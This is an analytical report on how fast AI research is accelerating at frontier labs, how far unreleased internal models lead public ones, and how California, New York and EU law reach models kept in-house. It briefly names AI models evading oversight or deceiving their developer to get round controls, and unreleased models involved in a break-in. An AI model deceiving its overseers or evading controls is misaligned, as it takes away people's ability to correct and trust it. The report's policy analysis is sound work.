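| 1.1 times (lowest estimate) | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times (all developers included) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.7 times (80% of the main estimate) | 2.4 times | 6 times |
| 1.9 times (main estimate) | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 2.9 times (highest estimate) | 4.8 times | 23 times |

METR's range for the overall speed-up is therefore consistent with almost any effect on researchers, from modest to extraordinary. The result also depends on giving labour and experiments equal weight. If labour had two thirds of the weight, a threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress would require about 5 times the labour instead of 9.

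Cotra notes that her figure of 10 fits surprisingly well with the 12-fold speed-up in the staff polls, but this is weak support because people are bad at estimating their own productivity. In April, Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview and said that its overall progress was well short of doubling. These statements seem to conflict, but they could both be true under the same model, in which quadrupling labour doubles algorithmic progress and raises the overall pace by only half.

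Whether Anthropic crossed the threshold depends only on the overall pace and its cause, so doubts about this arithmetic don't affect that judgment, but they do affect how worried to be about what comes next. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The analysis of bottlenecks is redacted, so outsiders can't tell how hard METR looked for them or how close any of them are. Experiments still have to wait for computing time, even when an agent writes the code quickly.

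Her claim about the threshold itself is a reasonable reading of METR's overall judgment, but the published numbers are not enough to confirm it. The main estimate is slightly below two, and the estimate that includes other developers is well below two. The scores also fit dprkay's alternative, a jump at Mythos plus a milder acceleration. But METR's interval extends to 2.8, so the numbers don't rule out her claim either.

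### Why confirmation comes months late

A company can test one model for a dangerous skill and have an answer in weeks. A rate of progress takes longer to measure, because it requires several models spread over time. Suppose the old pace was 15.5 points a year and the true pace doubles overnight to 31. The company finishes a new model every two months, and each score has a standard error of two points. The standard error of the new pace is then

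SE = 2 / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where tᵢ is the date of each model in years and t̄ is their average date. The sum under the root grows quickly as models accumulate over a longer period. The table shows the 95% interval for the speed-up, treating the old pace as known exactly.

| Time since the first new model | Models | 95% interval for the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 | 0.9 to 3.1 times |
| 6 months | 4 | 1.3 to 2.7 times |
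| 12 months | 7 | 1.7 to 2.3 times |
| 24 months | 13 | 1.9 to 2.1 times |

After four months, the company can't rule out that nothing has changed. After six months it can, but it can't distinguish a doubling from a 1.5-fold speed-up until the eighth month. After two years, it still couldn't distinguish a 1.97-fold speed-up from a doubling. METR's real interval, with about a year of data, was wider than the one in the table. Testing extra checkpoints of the same model would improve the estimate of that model's score but add little information about the trend.

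The cautious rule for a warning level is to act when the upper end of the interval reaches two. That rule doesn't help for the first four months here, because the interval would reach two even if the pace had not changed. It works well by six months, when the upper end would typically be about 1.7 with no real change and 2.7 with a doubling. METR's interval for Anthropic, 1.5 to 2.8, would have triggered such a rule.

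Actual estimates have moved slowly like this. Mowshowitz recalls that Anthropic reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its late September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model, from its smallest line. METR's estimate, which included newer internal models, was 1.9. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at public models could still have argued in November that there had been one jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

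Even a perfect measurement would come late. A better research method has to produce better algorithms, and the company has to train a model with them, before anyone can score the result. By the time the trend in scores changes, staff may have been working at the new speed for months. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that a company that waits for such results can make its safety decision after the work the decision was supposed to govern.

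The words "observe or expect" in Anthropic's policy allow the company to avoid this problem by acting on early signs, such as how quickly staff finish experiments or how fast training methods improve, and on forecasts for models it has not yet built. These indicators are less closely tied to capability than a finished model's score, so acting on them will cause more false alarms. Outsiders also can't check them unless the company publishes them, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts.

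### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic eventually relied on expectation. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, is dated 26 October. The company amended it twice in the next fifteen days, and Zinner compared the versions.

| Filing date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened |
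| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

Anthropic based the determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, since the system card was about a single model and the determination was about where the company's research is heading. But by the next day, a reader who had seen only the system card would have had the wrong impression of the company's position.

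Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. It is odd for a safety decision of this size to appear first in a document for investors. A plausible reason is that investors can sue a company for hiding a serious risk, while admitting under a safety policy that a model has crossed a threshold mostly brings extra work. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much faster it expects to go, or when.

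Under the July policy, once the threshold is met, Anthropic intends to log all its critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. It also plans to search for jailbreaks more effectively than all the outsiders in its established bug-bounty programmes combined, and to publish risk reports on all this with at least one outside review. In the November filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of having met the threshold.

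A determination based on future models could also put into effect Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead of every competitor. METR assessed only Anthropic, so its assessment can't show whether Anthropic is clearly ahead.

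## Estimating from outside what a company has not released

Judging whether Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors requires knowing which models the staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind are using today. Outsiders rarely know this even about Anthropic. METR's assessment covered one company up to late October 2026. Outside that scope, competitors, governments and safety researchers have to estimate what companies are using internally.

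The best evidence is a list of internal models with scores and dates, which a company may publish months later. Feats that a company credits to an unreleased model are the next best evidence, followed by statements by staff. When none of these is available, an outsider can only extrapolate from the last public release.

### Measuring the gap in time and in capability

The internal-public gap is the difference between a company's best model in internal use and its best public one. People state it in weeks or points, and the two figures for the same model can give very different impressions of the gap's size.

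Partners got Claude Mythos Preview 42 days after Anthropic's staff, and the public waited 105 days for Fable 5, a model of the same class. Mythos Preview scored about 8 AECI points more than Opus 4.6, the best public Claude model when staff got access. Six weeks, three and a half months and about eight points are therefore all correct descriptions of the gap. An estimate is useful only if readers know who counts as having access and whether it measures a delay or a difference in ability.

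### METR's chart and Brinton's average

METR's chart of AECI scores places Anthropic's unnamed internal models at "the date most Anthropic employees could use them". In *If it's not safe for the public* (24 November 2026), Brinton used the chart to calculate the gap for every day from late February, when staff got the early version of Mythos Preview, to late September, when they got Model 4, the newest model on the chart. The gap averaged about 5 points.

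The method is to take the highest score each day among the models most staff could use, subtract the highest score among the models the public could use, and average the daily differences. The scores given earlier are enough to roughly reconstruct the first half of the period.

| Period in 2026 | Best internal model | Best public model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February to 15 April (51 days) | Mythos Preview, 161 | Opus 4.6, 153 | 8 points |
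| 16 April to 8 June (54 days) | Mythos Preview, 161 | Opus 4.7, about 156.5 | 4.5 points |

The gap averages 6.2 points over these 105 days. That is probably too high, because the February version of Mythos Preview may have scored below 161 and Opus 4.8 may have narrowed the gap before June. That average still fits Brinton's figure if the gap was smaller over the summer. There is some evidence for this, since two of the internal models on the chart were less than two points ahead of their public counterparts.

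The gap therefore rises when staff get a new model and falls when the public gets it. An average gap of 5 points could include several weeks at 8, when a missing safeguard would matter most.

Brinton gets 5.4 points after counting the period in June when Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5, and 4.5 under another variation. The higher figure passes a rough check. Raising an average over about 213 days by 0.4 points takes about 85 point-days. The public was without Fable 5 for 19 days, so the model would have to be four or five points better than the next best public one, which is a plausible lead for a Mythos-class model over an Opus model.

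The choice of dates has a larger effect. The calculation starts on the day of the biggest known jump, which raises the average. If the gap had been 2 points for the three months before that, an average starting in late November 2025 would be about 4.1. The calculation also stops when Model 4 arrives, so it leaves out whatever gap that model opened.

### Converting five points into months

The table converts points into time using Anthropic's old pace of 15.5 points a year and METR's estimates of how much faster progress has become.

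| Pace | Points a year | Time needed for 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 15.5 | 3.9 months |
| 1.5 times (lower end of METR's interval) | 23.3 | 2.6 months |
| 1.9 times (METR's main estimate) | 29.5 | 2.0 months |
| 2.8 times (upper end) | 43.4 | 1.4 months |

The old pace comes from Anthropic and METR measured its speed-up against its own baseline, but the two seem to match. METR's baseline period, as Bot Mutiny describes it, ends at almost the same point as Anthropic's, in the autumn of 2025. The slopes also agree. dprkay puts the recent trend on METR's chart at about 29 points a year, and dividing that by 1.9 gives an old pace of 15.3 points a year. If the old pace were instead the 13.6 points a year from the Opus 4.7 system card, five points would be 4.4 months of old progress rather than 3.9.

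Anthropic would have needed about four months to gain five points at its old pace, but it needed about two at its 2026 pace. If the public got every model after the same delay, the average gap would equal the pace multiplied by that delay, so two months is the better estimate of how far behind the public was.

The scores are uncertain, as well as the pace. If each model's score has a standard error of two points, as in the previous section's example, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2.8. Averaging over 213 days reduces this error less than one might expect, because the calculation uses only a few scores and uses Mythos Preview's on about half the days. An average gap of 3 or 7 points would not be surprising.

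A sceptical estimate from September 2026 puts the usual delay at two to six weeks for an update to an existing model and one to three months for a new base model (one from a new pretraining run). It is uncertain who made the estimate, so readers can't judge what information that person had access to, and the estimate is only as credible as the dated cases that support it.

The internal models that were less than two points ahead led by about three weeks, within the range for updates. The 105 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are slightly above the range for new base models. Brinton's average, converted at the recent pace, falls in the middle of that range. The two estimates seem to conflict only if the five points are converted at the old pace, which gives four months compared with the sceptic's three.

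GPT-4's 218 days are a clear exception, though that count starts at the end of training, and staff usually get access to a model some time later.

### What dated snapshots leave out

Most companies publish nothing like METR's chart. An outsider can still tell when internal use of a model began if its system card gives the date staff got access, as the one for Mythos Preview did. But this works only for models that the company eventually describes in public, and leaving out the others biases the result.

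Suppose a company gives its staff a new model every eight weeks. It releases each of the first three to the public after six weeks but never releases the fourth, which staff use for thirty weeks. An outsider would see three six-week delays and conclude that the company is six weeks ahead of its public releases. The public record leaves out the fourth model, which had the longest delay, because it was never released. It also leaves out models still waiting for release, which are the ones an outsider most wants to know about.

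A better record would list every known unreleased model along with its minimum delay. If a company acknowledged a model ten weeks ago and hasn't released it, the entry would be "at least ten weeks". The unreleased 2026 OpenAI model in the Hugging Face attack would belong in this record, but it should not count as a model that staff were still using months later, because OpenAI isolated its weights.

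METR's chart avoids most of this problem because it includes models that Anthropic had not named. But the scores are Anthropic's own, and METR found some of the company's redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. Outsiders therefore can't assume that the chart shows every model staff were using.

The dating rule also narrows the gap. If a small test group had each model two weeks before most employees, the gap for that group would be about 1.1 points wider at the recent pace.

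Finally, a snapshot may show an unfinished checkpoint whose low score understates the lead the company will have a few weeks later.

### Feats by unreleased models

A feat is a result that a company credits to a model nobody outside the company can use. It can show that the company had a certain ability by a certain date. The best examples are in mathematics, because others can check a proof without seeing the model that produced it.

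| Made public | Feat | What the company disclosed about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Gold medal-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | An OpenAI model that the public would not get for months |
| 10 August 2026 | A large improvement on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis | An "unreleased research version" of Claude |
| 8 September 2026 | A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow | An OpenAI model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" |
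| 20 November 2026 | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis | An unreleased version of Claude |

OpenAI's olympiad model was an early sign that a company's latest product can be a misleading guide to its capabilities. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August while holding back this model, which had much stronger mathematical skills. An outside estimate based on GPT-5 would have understated OpenAI's mathematical capabilities even on launch day.

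The case doesn't show that OpenAI was months ahead in general. A model can be excellent at olympiad problems but worse than GPT-5 at programming or following instructions, which may be one reason to hold it back. No general score for the model was available, so an outsider could have placed it well above GPT-5 or below it on a broad index without contradicting anything OpenAI had shown.

The Navier–Stokes result is more informative about timing. GPT-6 Astra had gone to its first outside users on 3 September. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced five days later that a next-generation model had produced the solution, so the company was already well ahead of its newest product in the week of the launch. The announcement set off a dispute over how OpenAI had reached the result and who deserved credit. That dispute affects how much of the result can be credited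 to the model, but it does not cast doubt on the model's existence.

### The two results on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the relevant zeros of the zeta function, the points where it equals zero, lie on one line. If this is true, mathematicians can say very precisely how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an employee asked an unreleased Claude to attempt a proof. Claude failed, but in the process it showed that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6%. Two mathematicians at Anthropic validated the work, and Claude also wrote a version that a computer can check.

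Anthropic wrote in August that it did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A little over three months later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved it with Claude. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge published millions of lines of computer-checkable code with the announcement.

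The two results became public on 10 August and 20 November, but the work was done earlier, so the dates don't show that Anthropic's internal models improved enormously between them. The August post describes the attempt only as recent, and a proof of that length must have taken some time to produce and check. Alpöge had also waited before announcing it. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes him calling the timing "horrible" and adding that he "could not live" if he waited longer. Anthropic therefore had a model capable of this work before the announcement, but how long before is unknown.

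The amount of human help may also have changed. In August, an employee asked Claude to seriously attempt the problem. In November, a professional mathematician worked with it on a proof. Some of the difference may come from Alpöge's skill, or from running the model for longer, rather than from a better model.

### How effort and selection inflate a feat

Computing power can make a public model and an internal one look further apart than they are. Suppose a model has one chance in a thousand of solving a problem on any attempt. A user who makes ten attempts succeeds about 1% of the time. A company that makes 10,000 succeeds almost every time, since the chance of at least one success is

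1 − (1 − 0.001)^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

The company would then announce a feat that no customer had managed, even if customers had the same model. OpenAI used on the order of 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem. They worked as a group, so the formula doesn't describe them exactly, but the scale is far beyond what most outsiders can afford. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies apply roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users.

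Companies also choose which of their models' achievements to announce. They don't list the famous problems that an internal model failed to solve after a month of work, so readers can't tell how often the model succeeds and may overestimate it. Readers may also underestimate skills that a company would prefer not to advertise. For example, a company might publicize a mathematical proof but keep a new ability to break into computers secret for months.

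Outsiders can test whether a company used a hidden model to prove a theorem by giving the same problem to the newest public model, with a similar amount of computing power. If the public model succeeds, the company's proof was evidence of effort more than of a hidden model. But once a proof is public, later models may find it online or learn it in training, so testers would need a comparable unsolved problem. Few outsiders could pay for an attempt at a problem as large as the Riemann hypothesis.

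Feats are therefore more useful for setting a minimum for the gap than for measuring it. After 8 September, nobody could reasonably estimate the lead of OpenAI's unreleased models over its public ones at zero, but the result gave no basis for choosing between two months and six.

### Statements by staff

Employees know which models they use, so an exact statement from one of them can be better evidence than an impressive result from an unreleased model. But most of their statements are vague, and they have reasons to exaggerate or downplay.

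Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming tool Codex, wrote on 5 September 2026 that Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He added that productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI would launch some products at its developer conference that autumn instead of in mid-2027. Liberty cites this as a sign of how much a company gains by using its best model before anyone else can.

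The statement confirms that staff were using Astra before its release and that at least one senior manager thought it made a large difference. The "six months" refers to a product schedule, not to Astra's lead over the public models or to how long staff had used it. Sottiaux also wrote the statement two days after the first customers got Astra, when calling it a secret weapon was good advertising.

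OpenAI's figures on its own research are more exact but have a similar limitation. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. Liberty warns that this does not make research 3.1 times faster. The figures also measure only staff use of AI, which can rise for months without a new model.

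Even a detailed account may not show which model was used. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, described having Claude rewrite a desktop application over more than two weeks, using thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of agents. Liberty had assumed that these were Mythos or Fable models, but acknowledges that Cherny may have been using an unreleased model. A company that organises agents well can get results from a public model that look as if they came from an unreleased one.

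Companies have the most reason to play down a model when admitting its ability would bring new duties or attract regulators. For instance, Anthropic's public risk report in August stated more confidently than the private one that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace. Before a product launch, a round of hiring or a sale of shares, companies have the most reason to boast. People can also exaggerate because they are worried, as the employees who spoke to Axios in November may have done.

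A statement deserves more weight if it names a model and a date, if other people can check it later, or if it goes against the speaker's interest. OpenAI's claim that its next model was "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra came with a result that mathematicians could examine. The claim is also somewhat more believable because OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra that week and had little to gain from telling customers it already had something better.

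### Extrapolating from the last public release

Without any inside evidence, an outsider can assume that a company has kept improving its models at its usual pace since it built the last one it released. A simple estimate is

gap today ≈ r × (d + ℓ − h)

- r is the pace in points a day.
- d is the number of days since the last public release.
- ℓ is the usual delay between wide staff use and public release.
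- h is half the usual interval between new internal models.

The delay ℓ accounts for the time staff had the public model before its release. The last term accounts for the gaps between new internal models, since on a typical day the newest one is already half an interval old. If the result is negative, staff probably don't have anything better than the public model yet.

This method gives an average, so it underestimates the gap when a company makes a jump. On 24 February 2026, 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, and the true gap was up to 8 points. At Anthropic's old pace of 15.5 points a year, with a delay of 60 days and a half-interval of 25 days, the formula gives a gap of 54 days of progress, or 2.3 points.

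The pace of progress is hard to estimate from outside because the recent acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when internal models are included. Someone who uses only public scores will therefore tend to underestimate the gap between released and internal models when progress is speeding up.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. dprkay fitted a line to Anthropic's recent Opus models alone and got 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The two rates can't both continue for long, since the weaker Opus models would soon overtake the stronger Mythos models. dprkay suggests that the Opus models may have been catching up by learning from Mythos, in which case their pace should slow.

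The starting point is easier to find on the time horizon scale because METR tests public models itself. Kinniment and colleagues reported a time horizon of 27 hours in November. Two months of hidden progress at their doubling time would bring a company's internal model to about 40 hours. This estimate assumes that public and internal models are on the same trend, which did not hold for Mythos Preview.

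### Whether the gap is growing

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) argues that the gap will widen by default, partly because a fixed delay produces a larger gap when progress is faster. A 60-day delay amounted to about 2.5 points at Anthropic's old pace and amounts to about 4.8 at the recent one. If the pace doubled again, it would amount to 9.5.

Patel also expects the delay to grow. Releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't help the company's internal research, such as building classifiers and user interfaces, arranging secure access through cloud providers, and training the model to make slides and videos. A company racing to automate AI research has less and less reason to do this work. It might also come to fear that each release will provoke a public backlash over lost jobs, which it could avoid by keeping its models private.

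The same prediction appeared in AI Frontiers in August 2025, on the grounds that a company would not want to give competitors a tool that speeds up research. The record since then supports it only in part. After training ended, the public waited about half as long for a model of the Mythos class as it had for GPT-4. Progress roughly doubled in speed over the same period, so each delay comes to about nine points if the old pace of 15.5 also applied to GPT-4. This is a loose comparison between two companies, but it gives no sign that the delay had lengthened by mid-2026.

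The main reason Patel's prediction might not come true is that companies need revenue from customers to pay for computing power. A company that stops releasing its best models will lose customers to a rival that keeps releasing its own. Patel thinks this will matter less as the race gets closer to superintelligence, because the winner could expect to earn far more later. It is hard to predict how companies will weigh current revenue against those later earnings, and the delay before release could change quickly if they shelve one or two models.

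### Working out a range

An outsider who needs a figure for a particular company on a particular day can proceed as follows.

1. Decide what counts as internal and public. Wide staff use and general sale are the easiest to date.
2. List every model with known dates. Enter unreleased ones with a minimum delay, and note any that the company has taken away from its own staff.
3. Choose a low, a middle and a high delay from this list, and a pace for each.
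4. Put these into the formula for today's date.
5. Use feats and credible staff statements to raise the low end if they rule it out.
6. Write down the date of the estimate, because it goes out of date within weeks.

The table makes this estimate for Anthropic as of 5 December 2026. It assumes that the public got Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the date of the Mythos 5.2 system card, which was 26 days earlier. The low case uses the shortest delay in the sceptical estimate and METR's 1.4-fold speed-up, the one that includes all developers. The middle case uses Brinton's average, and the high case uses the 105 days from Mythos Preview to Fable 5. The last column applies the same number of days to a public model with a 27-hour horizon.

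| Case | Delay | Points a year | Gap in AECI points | Internal time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 14 days | 21.7 | 0.9 | 30 hours |
| Middle | 60 days | 29 | 4.8 | 40 hours |
| High | 105 days | 29 | 8.4 | 53 hours |

A reasonable estimate is therefore about 5 points, with a range from 1 to 8. The true figure could fall outside this range. With the upper end of METR's interval for the pace, the high case rises to 12.6 points, and no assumed pace accounts for another jump like the one in February. The Riemann proof makes the low case less likely, but it doesn't justify a particular higher number because nobody knows how much of the proof came from a better model.

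The same calculation is less reliable for OpenAI or Google DeepMind because neither has published a series of dated internal scores like the one in METR's chart. An outsider has to use Anthropic's delays or rely on one or two cases, so the estimated range should be wider for these companies, even if the central estimate is the same.

New findings should change the estimate in different ways.

| Finding | Change to the estimate |
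|---|---|
| The company releases a stronger model | Restart the count of days, but keep the delay, since staff may already have the next one |
| A system card gives the date when staff got a model | Replace the assumed delay with the real one |
| The company shelves a model that staff keep using | Raise the high end for as long as they use it |
| The company also withdraws the model from staff | Leave it out from that date |
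| A public model matches a feat with similar computing power | Stop counting the feat as evidence of a gap |
| A public model fails at it under the same conditions | Raise the low end for that skill |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three disclosures that would help with some of this: how much of the company's AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides up its computing power. A sudden rise in the first could mean that staff have a better model, though better tools might have the same effect. None of the three gives the size of the gap directly.

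The company also plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside it, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. These evaluators could replace most of the calculation above by publishing the newest internal model's score and the date staff got access to the model.

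## Writing rules that reach unreleased models

Evaluators inside Anthropic can publish a model's score and start date only because the company gives them access, which it could later withdraw. A law could require every large developer to disclose such facts, or to wait before using a new model for research. Legislators in the United States and Europe have started with disclosure, but most of what they require is due when a model is released.

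In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses out of public view. In Fortune's *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who say companies have often put no safeguards on internal use.

### What California's SB 53 requires, and when

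California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Much of the law's timing depends on how it defines "deploy". According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count.

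A large developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. The company does not have to publish a report when its own staff start using the model.

A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also cover how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risk from internal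 use.

An earlier draft of the bill would have made companies publish risk assessments for models in internal use, which no major developer was doing in July 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Late amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The lower maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

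The dates of Claude Mythos Preview show how these duties work in practice.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Duty under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff get the model | Follow the framework; nothing to publish about the model |
| March | METR tests it | None, because an evaluation is not a deployment |
| 7 April | Partners get it | Publish a transparency report by this date |

Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, so the restricted release to partners was enough to make the facts public. If the company had kept the model for its own staff, the law would not have required a public report. The confidential summaries would not necessarily have come sooner either. A company that sent one on 23 February would not owe the next until 23 May, more than six weeks after the partners got the model. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by 78% between two such summaries.

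The law also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. This duty covers internal use, but the definition is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a company might not have to report the theft of its strongest unreleased model under that heading. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only if OpenAI's models had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Even then, the law excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour, and lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test is that kind of evaluation.

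### New York, Illinois and the gaps in the state laws

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares California's SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, the EU AI Act and a bill in the US Senate. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly the same rules as California's law on internal use, including the confidential summaries every three months. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Large developers must also register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew every two years. But the law lacks California's whistleblower protections. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

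Neither California nor New York defines "extensively". As Kwon and Casper point out, it could refer to how long staff have used a model, how much they use it or how far they rely on it. Giving a small test group access to Mythos Preview on the first day presumably did not count as extensive use, but giving most employees access presumably did. Many cases would be harder to classify, such as a model that only thirty people use but that runs thousands of agents on the company's training code.

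The laws also work better for a product that stays the same between versions than for a model that changes every week. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be much more capable. The company decides when its models have changed enough to need a new disclosure, and it can treat every small change as too minor to count.

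When officials do receive a summary, it contains the company's description of its assessment, not the underlying test results. Neither state can check that description independently. New York's register shows officials which companies to ask, but not which models those companies have. Not knowing the models is the more serious problem, because the leading developers are already well known.

The 2025 Senate bill would let the US government request a developer's code, training data and weights. It would also ban deploying a model that breaks the rules, but it defines deployment to cover only models that leave the developer's custody, so the ban would not apply to a model the developer keeps in-house.

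Legislators have defined deployment more broadly elsewhere. Colorado's 2024 AI law defined "deploy" as using a high-risk AI system, and several bills in Congress counted an organisation that operates AI "for internal use" as a deployer. If SB 53 had also counted internal use as deployment, Anthropic's transparency report on Mythos Preview would have been due six weeks earlier.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers a model kept in-house

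The European Union's AI Act might already apply to unreleased models. Andrš (2026) raised the question in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* because an unreleased OpenAI model had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Andrš argues that companies can't assume the models they keep in-house are outside the law.

Whether the EU AI Act reaches unreleased models depends on the difference between an AI system and a general-purpose AI model. A system is the working product, such as a coding agent with its tools, and the model is the network inside it. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service, including those it supplies "for own use" in the EU. Apollo Research therefore thinks it is arguable that the Act applies once a company releases a system internally or externally, or once people in the EU use the output of an internal system.

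For models, the wording is less helpful, because the main provision mentions only placing them on the market. There are two ways round this:

- Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory text, covers a company that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service. The model then counts as placed on the market. Staff nearly always use a model through tools and other software, so Kwon and Casper think most models in internal use would fall under the Act this way.
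- The European Commission's guidelines give examples of placing a model on the market. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, they include use in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others.

The guidelines' example seems to fit Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code in the company's products. It fits less well if staff use a model only to study training methods for a successor a year away, because the company could keep selling its current products without that work.

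The dispute over research concerns Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Apollo Research reads this as exempting experiments, pretraining and post-training. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that it also exempts the tests behind the 2026 break-ins. The Commission may soon answer the question. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that it planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month.

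On the wording alone, the lawyers' argument has merit for OpenAI's unreleased model, provided that the company was only testing it. If staff were already using it for real tasks in the EU, the tests no longer came before its entry into service. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in the same attack, because it was already on sale, and testing a released model is hard to describe as research that precedes its release.

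A separate exemption covers systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think it is meant for systems such as models that researchers make to study misbehaviour. They think using AI to speed up the development of commercial models should not qualify. They wrote in January that key boundaries of the Act remained untested.

If the Act does apply, its code of practice requires more than the state laws do. Companies that sign the code must assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and test again after certain changes in the compute used to train or run the model or in its access to tools. But the detailed report on a model is due only when the company places it on the market. Kwon and Casper expect regulators to see little more than a high-level safety framework for a model that stays inside the company. That may be too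 pessimistic if Recital 97 applies, because the model would then count as placed on the market and would seem to need a report as well.

| Law | Detailed report on a model | Information about internal use | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Public, by the day a third party gets the model for use | Confidential summary every three months | Within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Public, by the day a third party gets the model for use | Confidential summary every three months, and registration of the company | Within 72 hours |
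| EU AI Act and code | To the regulator, on placing the model on the market | A general safety framework, unless internal use counts as placing on the market | Throughout the model's life |

### What a disclosure rule could ask for

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evidence about risk should be public before anyone relies on auditors to verify companies' promises. Companies don't make standard safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. An auditor can therefore do little more than replace the company's private judgment with another. If the evidence were public, many researchers could work out what the standards should be.

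This is a good argument against relying on confidential summaries alone. A state emergency office is unlikely to have people who can tell a strong assessment from a weak one, and nobody else is allowed to read them. But publishing everything would give rivals and attackers useful details, the reason Anthropic gave for redacting METR's assessment. It is much less sensitive to disclose that a model exists, when staff got it and how it scored on tests of dangerous skills, because this would reveal little to a competitor about how to build one.

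If a law had required companies to publish those facts within 14 days of making a model widely available to staff, the public would have learned about Mythos Preview by 10 March, four weeks before the system card was published. A company could still keep its training methods and forecasts confidential, or show them only to a regulator.

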